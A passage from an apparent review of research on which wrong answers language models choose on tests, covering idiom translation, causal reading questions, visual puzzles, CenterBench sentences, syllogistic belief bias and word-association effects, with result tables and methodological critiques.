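Some of the errors may also be defensible answers. For example, "An inch ahead is darkness" warns that nobody can foresee what is coming, which is a fair reason to check exam papers twice. Native speakers checked a sample of the situations for coherence and cultural fit, but only language models judged the finished sets of options.

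### Idioms translated word for word

A model that translates an idiom word for word makes a more specific mistake than one that picks a proverb on the wrong theme. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, gave models an idiom in one language and asked for the option with the same meaning in another. One Chinese idiom describes someone who kills without blinking. The English key is "fish-blooded", and the three distractors are:

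- **Literal translation:** "kill without blinking an eye".
- **Shared word:** "bat an eyelash", a real idiom that overlaps with the literal translation but means something else.
- **Opposite meaning:** "have a heart of gold", a real idiom from a related context.

The following error shares come from the published choice rates for idioms translated into English. For models whose thinking mode can be turned off, the figures are with it off.

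| Model | Accuracy | Literal translation | Shared word | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 71% | 20% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.2% | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.3% | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.6% | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.0% | 42% | 35% | 23% |

These preferences are far stronger than those in the proverb tests. The literal translation also makes up a larger share of the better models' errors. When the target language was neither English nor Chinese, Qwen3-8B chose the literal translation on 56 per cent of items and the correct answer on only 24 per cent.

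Every model in the table picked the opposite-meaning idiom less often than any other wrong option. That idiom comes from a related context, so a model that chose by topic alone should pick it often. The models' errors apparently followed the wording of the source idiom more than its topic. Even Ministral 8B, which barely beat guessing, seems to have distinguished the meanings well enough to avoid some of the opposites.

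Choosing the literal translation may not always be a misreading. "Kill without blinking an eye" is not an established English idiom, but most readers would understand it, and it arguably conveys the Chinese better than "fish-blooded" does. The keys are often inexact because a program paired idioms whose dictionary definitions were similar. Human raters checked 200 Chinese–English pairs and judged 65.5 per cent fully equivalent, 24 per cent partly equivalent and 10.5 per cent not equivalent. Where the key is inexact, the literal translation could be the better answer.

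Ye and colleagues also ran an options-only test. The model picked the correct option 35.7 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. But they left out the literal translation, the distractor that attracts the most errors, because it is by design the only option that is not an idiom. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would favour or avoid that option for its style without seeing the source idiom.

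The labels are not fully reliable either. Qwen-Max wrote the distractors, and the researchers checked 200 items by hand, counting an item as valid only if all its options matched their intended types. They accepted 163, or 81.5 per cent, so almost one item in five has at least one mislabelled option. Random mislabelling would make the differences between types look smaller, so it probably cannot explain a share of 71 per cent.

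### Changing one part of the correct meaning

Another way to make a precise distractor is to start from the correct explanation and change one detail. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, did this with Arabic proverbs and Egyptian idioms, using *semantic roles*, the parts that people and things play in an event, such as who acts and who is affected. An Egyptian proverb advises against selling water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that one should not try to outsmart experts. Replacing "experts" with "beginners" would change one role and leave the rest intact. (The replacement is an invented example.)

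The researchers asked 22 models to choose between a correct and an incorrect explanation. In one version of the test, GPT-4.1 wrote any plausible but wrong explanation. In the other, it changed a single role in the correct explanation. If wrong options are more attractive when they are closer to the correct answer, the second version should be harder.

It was not. Average accuracy fell from 86.57 to 86.36 per cent on proverbs and rose from 76.29 to 78.52 per cent on idioms. The paper also reports 78.52 as the average for a subset of 150 idioms in a different comparison, so the rise may partly reflect a mix-up between sets of items. With only two options, every error falls on the same distractor, so the study can compare only accuracy, not error shares.

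A simple explanation is that models mostly either knew an idiom or guessed. With two options, an accuracy of 76 per cent would mean that they knew about 53 per cent of the idioms, and the wording of the distractor would make no difference. GPT-4.1 also wrote both kinds of distractor from the correct explanation without seeing the idiom, so it could not base them on a literal reading, the mistake that many models made in Ye and colleagues' test.

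In a separate task, models chose which of two idioms suited a sentence. Average accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent when they chose between explanations of the same 150 idioms. Attia and colleagues conclude that using an idiom is harder for models than understanding it. They may well be right, but the two tasks also used different kinds of wrong options. A native speaker picked the wrong idioms by hand, and these may have been more convincing than the wrong explanations GPT-4.1 wrote.

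### True but irrelevant, or plausible but unsupported

Idiom tests depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks. When a passage supplies the facts, a wrong answer is more likely to show what the model did with them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, wrote three questions about each of 4,145 passages. One asks about a cause, one about the result of a possible action (an intervention), and one about what would have happened if the past had been different (a counterfactual). Each question has five options, and the distractors are of four types:

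- An *irrelevant fact* is in the passage but does not answer the question. If brake failure caused a car crash, the distractor might be that the car was on Main Street.
- An *unfounded statement* contains something that readers cannot infer from the passage.
- A *contradictory statement* conflicts with the passage or with the question's premise.
- A *causal reversal* swaps cause and effect.

The researchers give the error shares of two models:

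| Distractor type | Gemini 3 Flash: cause | Intervention | Counterfactual | Qwen3-4B: cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 46% | 21% | 16% | 55% | 27% | 24% |
| Unfounded | 29% | 46% | 51% | 22% | 39% | 37% |
| Contradictory | 12% | 18% | 26% | 6% | 21% | 34% |
| Causal reversal | 14% | 15% | 7% | 17% | 13% | 5% |

If each item has one distractor of each type, as the number of options suggests, an even spread would be 25 per cent. Both models depart from it in similar ways. On questions about causes, they mostly chose facts from the passage that had nothing to do with the cause. On the hypothetical questions, they turned to statements that the passage did not support. (The error totals in the paper are somewhat higher than its accuracy figures imply, so the shares are approximate.)

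Li and colleagues conclude that models become less faithful to the passage as the questions get harder. This may be partly because a hypothetical question asks for an outcome that the passage usually does not state, so a fact copied from the passage no longer looks like an answer, but an invented outcome does. In one of the paper's examples, a man has a blocked artery, and the question is what a procedure to open it would achieve. The passage supports the answer that blood flow would return. The claim that mortality would also fall by 50 per cent has the right form and suits the medical topic, but the figure is not in the passage.

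The way the researchers selected items may also have made unfounded statements more attractive. To prevent models from answering from memory, they kept only pairs of events that three language models classified as causally unrelated when given the events without the passage. A model that relies on general knowledge will therefore often choose a wrong option. This makes the test useful for studying reliance on plausibility, but the share of each type of error may be different on ordinary reading questions.

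Models rarely chose causal reversals on counterfactual questions, where these options made up 5 to 7 per cent of errors. They reuse the passage's events and vocabulary, so a preference for familiar content alone would not explain why models avoided them.

### Right answer, wrong speaker

A wrong option can also express a real view from the period, but not the view of the person the question asks about. *Chronologic* includes many questions of this kind, set between 1831 and 1930. One asks what Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have said in 1922 about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer, which comes from Basu's book, is that Indians themselves took the lead. A distractor from an 1882 government report credits Macaulay. A model that chose it would have answered the general question coherently but ignored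 whose opinion the question asked for.

The results under text-likelihood scoring show how hard it is to draw that conclusion. On questions that ask for a missing sentence or phrase, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B were right 8.6 and 10.8 per cent of the time. Each question has three to seven distractors, so random choice would be right at least one time in eight. The researchers think style drew the models towards wrong options. Modern language models wrote many of the distractors, and a model trained mainly on recent text assigns a higher probability to modern prose than to a genuine Victorian sentence. After further training on texts from the period, the 7B model reached 36.2 per cent.

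That training could have taught the model historical facts as well as old-fashioned prose, so the improvement can't be attributed to style alone. Still, it complicates the finding that "partially valid" distractors usually beat the correct answer, because those options may have won as much for their wording as for the part of their content that was right. A researcher could separate the two effects by rewriting the correct answer and the distractors in the same style and scoring them again.

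### Visual puzzles without a favoured distractor

Labelled distractors do not always attract extra errors. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and checked two kinds of puzzle for a preference among the wrong options. In mental rotation, the test-taker sees an object made of cubes and picks the same object turned to a new angle. In paper folding, someone folds a sheet twice and punches a hole, and the test-taker picks the pattern of holes in the unfolded sheet. In both, one of the three distractors closely resembles the correct answer.

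The models did not favour it in either rotation (chi-square = 0.59, p = 0.44) or paper folding (chi-square = 0.42, p = 0.52). Separate tests of each item gave p-values below 0.05 for three of 25 rotation items and five of 50 folding items, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

In a third analysis, which allowed for answers to the same item being related, the estimated odds of choosing the similar distractor were 1.17 times the chance level for rotation and 1.09 times for paper folding. Neither differed significantly from 1. These odds correspond to about 37 and 35 per cent of errors, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The 95 per cent ranges, calculated from the standard errors, are roughly 26 to 50 and 28 to 43 per cent.

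Sinha and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are spread roughly evenly. The ranges rule out a preference as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's for literal translations, but not one as small as the average preference in the Arabic proverb test. The item-by-item tests are even weaker. If they used the seven models that the paper lists for its analysis of similar options, an item would remain significant after the correction only if all seven models chose the similar distractor.

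When people made errors on paper folding, they favoured the similar distractor (chi-square 6.12, p = 0.014), and they showed a weaker tendency to do so on rotation (p = 0.073). Thirty participants answered five questions of each kind and got about a fifth wrong, which leaves only about 30 errors per task. For a chi-square of 6.12 with so few errors, the similar distractor must have taken around 55 per cent of them. The designated distractors could therefore mislead people, at least on paper folding, but they did not noticeably mislead the models.

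### Possible reasons for the contrast

These studies used different models, materials and methods of choosing distractors, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference.

Ability is one likely factor. People solved about 80 per cent of the visual puzzles, while the models in the analysis of similar options solved 15 to 36 per cent. A mirror image can mislead only a test-taker who has worked out roughly what the rotated object should look like. A model that cannot do this has no basis for choosing the near miss over any other wrong picture. The results on Amharic proverbs fit this explanation, since the models barely understood the language and their errors were spread almost evenly across the wrong options.

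However, models with low accuracy do not always spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Ministral 8B scored close to chance on idioms, yet 42 per cent of its errors were literal translations. This may be because a model that knows the vocabulary of both languages can recognise a literal translation without knowing what the idiom means. If so, a distractor attracts models that have the skill needed to make the mistake but lack the skill needed to avoid it.

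A distractor's effect may also depend on what it resembles. Literal translations resemble the stem, and irrelevant facts come straight from the passage. Both attracted large shares of errors, although irrelevant facts did so only when the question was about a cause. The near-match proverbs, the explanations with one changed role and the similar pictures all resemble the key, and their effects ranged from modest to undetectable. Similarity to the key makes a distractor more attractive only if the model can at least partly work out the answer, but similarity to the stem can have an effect even when it can't.

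The medium could be a third factor. Language models learn from text which words and events go together, and these associations can make a verbal distractor seem plausible. A punched sheet of paper offers few such associations. But the visual tests also differ from the verbal ones in the ability they measure and the type of distractor they use, so comparing the two cannot show that the medium itself matters.

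An experiment could separate the last two factors by giving the same models items that contain one distractor similar to the stem and another similar to the key, in both words and pictures. The items would have to be easy enough for the models to score well above chance but hard enough that they still make several hundred errors.

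## Tests that set plausibility against what a sentence says

An error share can show that a model often picks one kind of wrong option, but not that plausibility is the reason. In the nurse-and-patient item, the position of "nurse" in the sentence or in the list of options could also explain that choice.

Matched pairs, such as that item and the more plausible version in which the nurse does the bandaging, can distinguish between these explanations. A model that answers by a rule unrelated to meaning, such as choosing the nearest noun, will be equally accurate on both versions. If a model does better on the plausible version, the content must have affected its answers.

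The difference in accuracy also gives a rough idea of how many errors plausibility causes. Suppose a model goes by plausibility alone in a share r of cases, and in the rest is right with probability a on either version. Then

$$A_{\text{plausible}} = r + (1-r)\,a, \qquad A_{\text{implausible}} = (1-r)\,a$$

and the gap between them is r. If the accuracies are 80 and 60 per cent, r is 20 per cent. The model gets 40 per cent of the implausible items wrong, so plausibility accounts for half of those errors. This only works if the two versions are equally hard in every other respect, which is difficult to arrange.

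### CenterBench

In October 2025, Madhusudan and colleagues published CenterBench, a large test built on this principle. It uses centre-embedded sentences like the one about the nurse, but the models write short answers instead of choosing from a list of options.

One of the implausible sentences is "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A reader can work it out in five steps:

1. *The waiter* starts the main clause, and its verb is still to come.
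2. *That* opens a second clause, which describes the waiter.
3. *The mailman* is the subject of this inner clause.
4. *Seated* is the inner clause's verb. It needs an object, and the clause describes the waiter, so the mailman seated the waiter. The inner clause is now complete.
5. *Delivered mail* goes with the noun that still has no verb, so the waiter delivered the mail.

In ordinary life it would be the other way round, since waiters seat people and mailmen deliver mail. A model that relies on what usually happens will therefore attach both verbs to the wrong noun.

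CenterBench has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each of six depths, or 360 in all. At depth one, a single clause sits inside another, as in the waiter sentence. At depth six, seven nouns come in a row, followed by their seven verbs in reverse order. There are six questions about each noun, which makes

$$2 \times 30 \times 6 \times (2+3+4+5+6+7) = 9{,}720$$

questions.

The two sets of sentences share their structure but not their words. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones. For the implausible ones, Claude Sonnet 4 listed typical actions for each animal, occupation or vehicle, and a program then gave each noun an action that belonged to the next noun in the sentence. Many of these actions take several words. The five verbs of one plausible sentence at depth four are "watched scared caught saw crawled", while those of an implausible one are "seated photographed read rights to lectured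 to delivered mail". A reader of the implausible sentence also has to work out where each verb ends. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy, so the effect of plausibility alone is probably smaller than the measured gap. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets differ in how often their words occur together as well as in how plausible the events are. They argue that the two cannot be separated, but swapping the nouns within one sentence would at least keep the verbs the same.

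The marking may also have favoured the plausible sentences slightly. A program compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers then checked all its marks for the plausible sentences by hand and corrected the 1 per cent that were wrong, mostly for answers that were incomplete but acceptable. They do not describe checking all the marks for the implausible sentences.

### Two very different gaps

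The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old. Without a reasoning mode, the models' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent at depth one to between 24 and 52 per cent at depth six. At the first two depths, they did about as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones. From depth three they did worse on the implausible ones, and by depth six the average gap was more than 9 percentage points.

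Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on meaning as sentences become more complex. That can be true even if plausible answers stay equally attractive. A model might follow the grammar whenever it can parse the sentence and fall back on plausibility only when it can't. Parsing would fail more often in deeper sentences, so the gap would widen.

The paper also reports a much larger gap, a median of 26.8 points for Claude. Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of the six depths and six question types. The 9-point figure is an average over three models and all question types at a single depth.

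That description is hard to reconcile with their own scores, in which Claude's 36 gaps average only 7.7 points. The 26.8 is more likely to be the difference between the median score for plausible sentences and the median for implausible ones, which can be far larger than a typical gap. If a model scored 20, 75 and 95 per cent on three kinds of question about plausible sentences, and 20, 50 and 90 per cent on the same kinds about implausible ones, the gaps would be 0, 25 and 5 points. The median gap would be 5 points, but the two medians, 75 and 50, would differ by 25. The 26.8 is therefore a poor guide to how much plausibility usually helped Claude.

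### Questions on which plausibility helps or hurts

The gap depends heavily on the type of question. The table's examples are about the sentence "The dog that the mailman startled barked", and the gaps are averages over the three models and six depths. A positive gap means the models did better on plausible sentences. The figure for the events leading up to an action is calculated from the paper's other scores.

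| Question | Correct answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| What did the dog do? | barked | +27.6 |
| Who startled the dog? | the mailman | +15.1 |
| What events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog | about +9 |
| How many entities are in the sentence? | 2 | +5.0 |
| What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | +1.8 |
| What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked | −5.6 |

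The first and fifth questions have the same answer, and both require the reader to connect "barked" with the right noun. Yet the gap almost disappears in the fifth, possibly because the first question names the dog, while the fifth refers to it only as "the entity that was startled." A model that has failed to parse the sentence can still choose "barked" in the first question because dogs bark. If that is the reason, much of the advantage on plausible sentences comes from simple associations between a noun and a verb, which a model can use without representing the whole event.

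On the question about consequences, the models were right 20.4 per cent of the time for implausible sentences and 14.8 per cent for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar events led the models to give a likely consequence instead of the one in the sentence. This would be a good example of a coherent misreading, but the scores may be this low partly because an odd question confused the models. When the question is about the dog, the required answer is "none", because nothing in the sentence happens after the barking.

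### What the reasoning modes changed

All three systems answered many more questions correctly with reasoning. For DeepSeek, this meant using a separate model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy at depth six, averaged over all question types.

| System | Reasoning | Plausible | Implausible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 51.5% | 38.7% | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 79.2% | 74.6% | 5 |
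| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 36.2% | 24.3% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 62.5% | 49.5% | 13 |
| DeepSeek | off | 40.0% | 31.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek | on | 68.7% | 53.3% | 15 |

With reasoning, only Claude's gap shrank, falling from 38 points to 3 on the questions about who did what. Gemini's overall gap hardly changed, and DeepSeek's grew. DeepSeek's grew partly because, without reasoning, it answered fewer than 20 per cent of the hardest questions correctly for either kind of sentence, which left little room for a difference. With reasoning, it answered 51 per cent correctly for plausible sentences and 34 per cent for implausible ones. Reasoning therefore helped with sentence structure but did not remove the influence of content. The researchers ran the reasoning modes only once per question, compared with ten times for the others, so small differences are uncertain.

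Reasoning sometimes made easy questions harder. At depth one, Gemini's accuracy on who-did-what questions about plausible sentences fell from 97 to 80 per cent.

The written reasoning gives some idea of how the errors arose. In one sentence about seven vehicles, a bicycle "orbited" an ambulance, and the next verb was "cycled around". Gemini chose "cycled around" for the bicycle and justified this by writing that it made sense. A simple miscount would have led to the same answer, because "cycled around" came right after the correct verb. The reasoning a model writes may also not reflect the real cause of its choice.

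Another question was who had read rights to the mailman. The correct answer was the teacher, but Gemini had misread the sentence as saying that the police officer read rights to the teacher. It then concluded that nobody had read rights to the mailman, and gave no answer. Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as a refusal to report an implausible event, but Gemini's conclusion followed from its earlier misreading.

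DeepSeek answered "the teacher" after 3,498 tokens, largely because it guessed that the questioner expected that answer. It had also concluded in its reasoning that the sentence didn't contain the answer. Claude identified the correct chain of events in 601 tokens. Two models can therefore get the same mark even if only one understood the sentence.

The paper's example of overthinking is less convincing. The sentence mentions a lawyer, a judge, a mayor and the lawyer's case, and the question is how many distinct entities it contains. All the reasoning models answered four. The answer key gives three, but the main text treats four as correct and criticises the models for doubting it. A case can reasonably count as an entity, so the question is at fault.

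### The human pilot

Madhusudan and colleagues also gave the questions to 24 volunteers. They used one plausible and one implausible sentence at each of the first four depths, and three people answered six questions about each sentence. On the plausible sentences, the volunteers were right 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent of the time at depths one to four. The volunteers did equally well on both kinds at depth one, better on the plausible sentence at depths two and four, and better on the implausible one at depth three.

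The researchers contrast this uneven pattern with the models' steadily widening gap, but the pilot is too small to show whether people and models differ. Each human score comes from 18 answers to questions about a single sentence. Even if those answers were independent, the standard error would be around 10 points, and one unusually easy sentence could reverse a result.

### Believable conclusions that do not follow

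In studies of *belief bias*, the test-taker judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. An example is the argument that everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it, because things without engines may need oil too. Someone who accepts the argument has probably judged the conclusion instead of the reasoning. The opposite error is to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd.

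Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 and made three variants of each by replacing the nouns with made-up words, reversing the premises, or doing both. The models answered "correct" or "incorrect" to each syllogism. They measured belief bias as accuracy on items where logic and belief agree, minus accuracy on items where they conflict. This bias averaged 10.8 points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models.

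However, the test isn't balanced. Going by the published totals, only 20 of the 78 conflict items are invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The other 58, which include the items with made-up words, are valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A model that tends to answer "incorrect" will therefore do badly on the conflict items, even if believability has no effect on its answers.

It is possible to calculate how large this effect should be. Let h be the share of valid arguments that a model accepts and f the share of invalid ones. If neither share depends on whether the conclusion is believable, the expected bias score is

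$$\frac{18h + 64(1-f)}{82} - \frac{58h + 20(1-f)}{78} \approx 0.52\,(1-h-f)$$

The table compares this with the published scores.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Published bias score | Expected from answering habit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 0% | +1.4 | +1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 0% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
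| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

The largest scores are weak evidence that belief influenced the models, because Llama 3.2 3B rejected most valid arguments of any kind, and the same habit could explain Qwen's whole score. Gemma's score is negative because it accepted too many arguments, which hides an apparent belief effect of about 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows an effect of about 10 points beyond its answering habit. The four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, all scored below 2 points. Belief therefore moderately influenced some 2025 models but hardly affected the best ones, at least on short arguments of a standard form.

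SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, made belief bias one of its tasks for 2026. It calls any influence of content on judgements of validity a *content effect*. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the English data as 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The organisers separately calculate two differences in accuracy that Poddar and colleagues' score mixes together. The first, between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable, detects a habit of giving one answer. The second, between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity, detects the influence of belief.

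The competition then averages the two differences and divides accuracy by the result. When the content effect is small, the ranking is very sensitive to changes in it. A system with 96 per cent accuracy scores 96 if its content effect is 1 point, but 48 if it is 2 points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), by one of the competing teams, found that this can unfairly penalise accurate systems when the sample is small, because noise can look like a content effect. The team also found a large content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model.

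Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often kept the bias of direct answers. In one case, a model accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion, that birds are not cows, was obviously true. Poddar and colleagues also found almost no change when they told models to think step by step. But their prompt required a one-word reply, so many models may not have written any steps.

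### Newer models and other kinds of bias

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested related biases in newer models. *DERELAB* (2026) examines whether a model gives up a conclusion after new information weakens it. In one type of problem, GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5 per cent of the time when its answer should have changed from yes to no. Its accuracy was 93.5 percentage points higher when the new information supported the earlier conclusion. The gap was 25 points in problems about properties that members of a category inherit. Gemma 4 12B had a gap of only 8 points, and a thinking mode reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B.

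This is confirmation bias, which concerns a conclusion already reached. It can occur separately from belief bias, which concerns what the model has learned about the world. The result needs the same check as before, because a model biased toward answering "yes" would also produce a large gap.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found an influence in the opposite direction. They used 200 short arguments of ten types, including some on which textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. For example, classical logic allows us to infer "If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" from "2 + 2 does not equal 5". Most people would reject this inference, but the reasoning models, which included gpt-oss-120b, nearly always accepted it. When the researchers told the models to use common sense, the two gpt-oss models still followed formal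 logic about as often as everyday judgement.

These models gave an absurd-sounding answer because a formal rule permits it, so they do not have a general preference for whatever sounds sensible. A test based on everyday judgement would mark that answer wrong, but the error would not show that the model had chosen by plausibility.

### Impossible but on topic

Tests of belief bias and CenterBench don't separate whether an answer suits the topic from whether what it describes could happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" with the same sentence ending in "brake". An explorer is unlikely to give out parking tickets, but it is possible. A brake cannot give anyone a ticket, although the word is closely related to cars.

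The researchers calculated the probability a model gives each sentence and counted how often the possible one had the higher probability. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to answer questions. The English test had 154 pairs for each comparison. The table illustrates the comparisons with another of their sentences, in which someone or something discovered the cure for a disease.

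| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible one preferred, Llama 3.1 8B | Range over 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98.1% | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 79.4% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79.4% | 68.4–84.5% |
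| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31.0% | 16.8–42.6% |

When both endings are related to the topic, or neither is, the models usually prefer the possible one, so they have some information about what can happen. But replacing "stamp" with "medication", while keeping "guest" as the other ending, lowers Llama's score from 79 to 31 per cent. The 40 models averaged 32 per cent in this last comparison, preferring the impossible event about two-thirds of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that the models prefer the related word, not just that they can't tell the sentences apart. The same comparison in Mandarin gave scores between 22 and 50 per cent.

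Larger models were no better. Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8 per cent, while the older and smaller Gemma 7B scored 41.3 per cent. Michaelov and colleagues also followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The models improved on all the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

Common words are easier to predict than rare ones, so the researchers checked whether this could explain the result. Word frequency had a strong effect, but relatedness and typicality still made a clear difference after the researchers accounted for it. They tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that requires a living one. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

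Most benchmarks can't reveal this preference because their correct answers are also the most typical ones. In a HellaSwag item that Michaelov and colleagues cite, a woman is trying to bathe a dog, and all four continuations describe things that could happen. A model can do well on such items without distinguishing unusual events from impossible ones.

### What carries over to multiple-choice errors

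The CenterBench results make it likely that plausibility causes some errors on multiple-choice questions about similar sentences, at least in models of that generation, but they give no reliable estimate of how many. A model writing a free answer can name any noun in the sentence, or decline to answer, as Gemini did. If the same question had offered "teacher", "police officer", "photographer" and "waiter", Gemini would have had to choose one. It might have picked "police officer", which fits the action best, or the option "teacher" might have led it to recheck the sentence.

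An accuracy gap also doesn't show which wrong answers the models gave. If plausibility is responsible, the extra errors on implausible sentences should mostly be answers that would make the events plausible. CenterBench's published scores record only whether answers were right, so they can't confirm this. The belief-bias tests offer only two options, so they can't confirm it either.

Michaelov and colleagues' result applies most directly to text-likelihood scoring, which also compares the probabilities of texts. Under that method, an impossible distractor that suits the topic could beat a correct answer that is merely unusual, because of how models learn to predict text. The result doesn't show that a model would make the same choice when shown both options and asked which event is possible. A model may assign "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" yet answer correctly when asked whether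 a brake can write a ticket.

A more direct test would combine matched pairs with labelled options. Each pair would consist of a sentence and the same sentence with its two people swapped. Both would have the same four options, rotated through all positions. Suppose a model answers the original nurse-and-patient items correctly 60 per cent of the time and the swapped items 80 per cent of the time. If plausibility explains the gap, "nurse" should account for a large share of the errors on the original items, and "patient" for far fewer errors on the swapped ones. If the extra errors are mostly "surgeon" or "window", the implausible sentence has lowered accuracy in some other way.

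## How training text and scoring can favour the option that fits

The matched pairs suggest that plausibility influences some answers, but not why it would. The usual explanation starts from how language models learn:

1. Training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next in its training text.
2. Some words often occur together in that text, such as "nurse" and "bandaged", so the model learns these associations.
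3. When a question contains one such word, its associates become more probable, whether or not they answer the question.
4. An option made of those words therefore starts ahead of the others.

### From training text to an answer

Training rewards likely text by design. For each token $w_t$, the penalty is $-\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, and training lowers the average penalty. This does not by itself favour association over meaning, because a model that works out who bandaged whom will also predict text better. But association alone may account for most of the reduction. Suppose that when a text mentions a nurse, a patient and a bandage, the nurse does the bandaging 95 per cent of the time. A model that gives each person a probability of 50 per cent has an average penalty of 1 bit. Always giving the nurse 95 per cent, without any parsing, lowers the average to 0.29 bits, so perfect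 parsing can remove only another 0.29 bits.

There is some evidence that models learn from words occurring together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a company and its CEO. The more often the two names occurred together in the training text, the more closely a simple linear formula captured how the model encoded the relation (a correlation of 0.82). Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argues that models trained further on a small amount of new text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself. Both findings concern how models store facts, and neither shows which wrong option a model will pick.

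The evidence that associated words gain probability is more direct. The base models tested by Michaelov and colleagues usually preferred an impossible sentence with a related word to a possible one without it. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, suggests that models may simply choose the subject that most often goes with a verb, which would cause errors on sentences like "The student taught the teacher English". In *CxMP*, this kind of bias was smaller in larger models, but model size made no difference in Michaelov and colleagues' test.

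How often people write about something also differs from how often it happens. "Green banana" appears far more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books, probably because nobody needs to be told that a banana is yellow. A model can therefore learn an association that people would not consider typical.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the explanation into a formula. One of their examples is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. In the theory, each answer depends on a cue in the prompt and an inference from it. "50 metres" leads to walking, and "car wash" leads to driving. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the frequencies of the misleading and the correct combination in the training text, and $c_s$ and $c^*$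 are the probabilities that each combination gives to its own answer, then approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c^*}$$

In the theory, the model favours the more frequent combination largely because of an assumption that, once the prompt has brought up the two cues, the rest of its content does not change their relative weight. A model that ignores the rest of the prompt will fall back on frequency. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a model has often seen the two cues together and learned which one matters.

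They also wrote 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting but unworkable option. DeepSeek got 36.4 per cent wrong, Claude 16.2, GPT 8.8 and Gemini 3.6. Gemini must have used the decisive detail in almost every prompt, so the assumption can hardly apply to it. They based the questions on associations that people had reported in a survey, not on how often those associations appear in training text. The errors are therefore evidence that tempting associations mislead models, but not that frequency in training is the cause.

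The explanation is weakest for letter scoring. Under text-likelihood scoring, a higher probability for the word "nurse" raises that option's score directly, but under letter scoring the model predicts "B", and a stem about wounds makes that letter more probable only if the model connects it with the nurse. The association would have to affect how the model compares the options internally, and the model would then have to turn the result into a letter. None of these studies traces that process. The student data are another reason for caution, since models' errors matched students' most common wrong answers more closely under letter scoring than under text-likelihood scoring. If those answers are popular because they suit the topic, word probabilities alone would predict a closer match under text-likelihood scoring.

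A useful test would be to replace "nurse" with a rarer term for the same job. If the model still picks that option's letter, its choice depended on the option's meaning rather than the probability of the word.

### One meaning, several wordings

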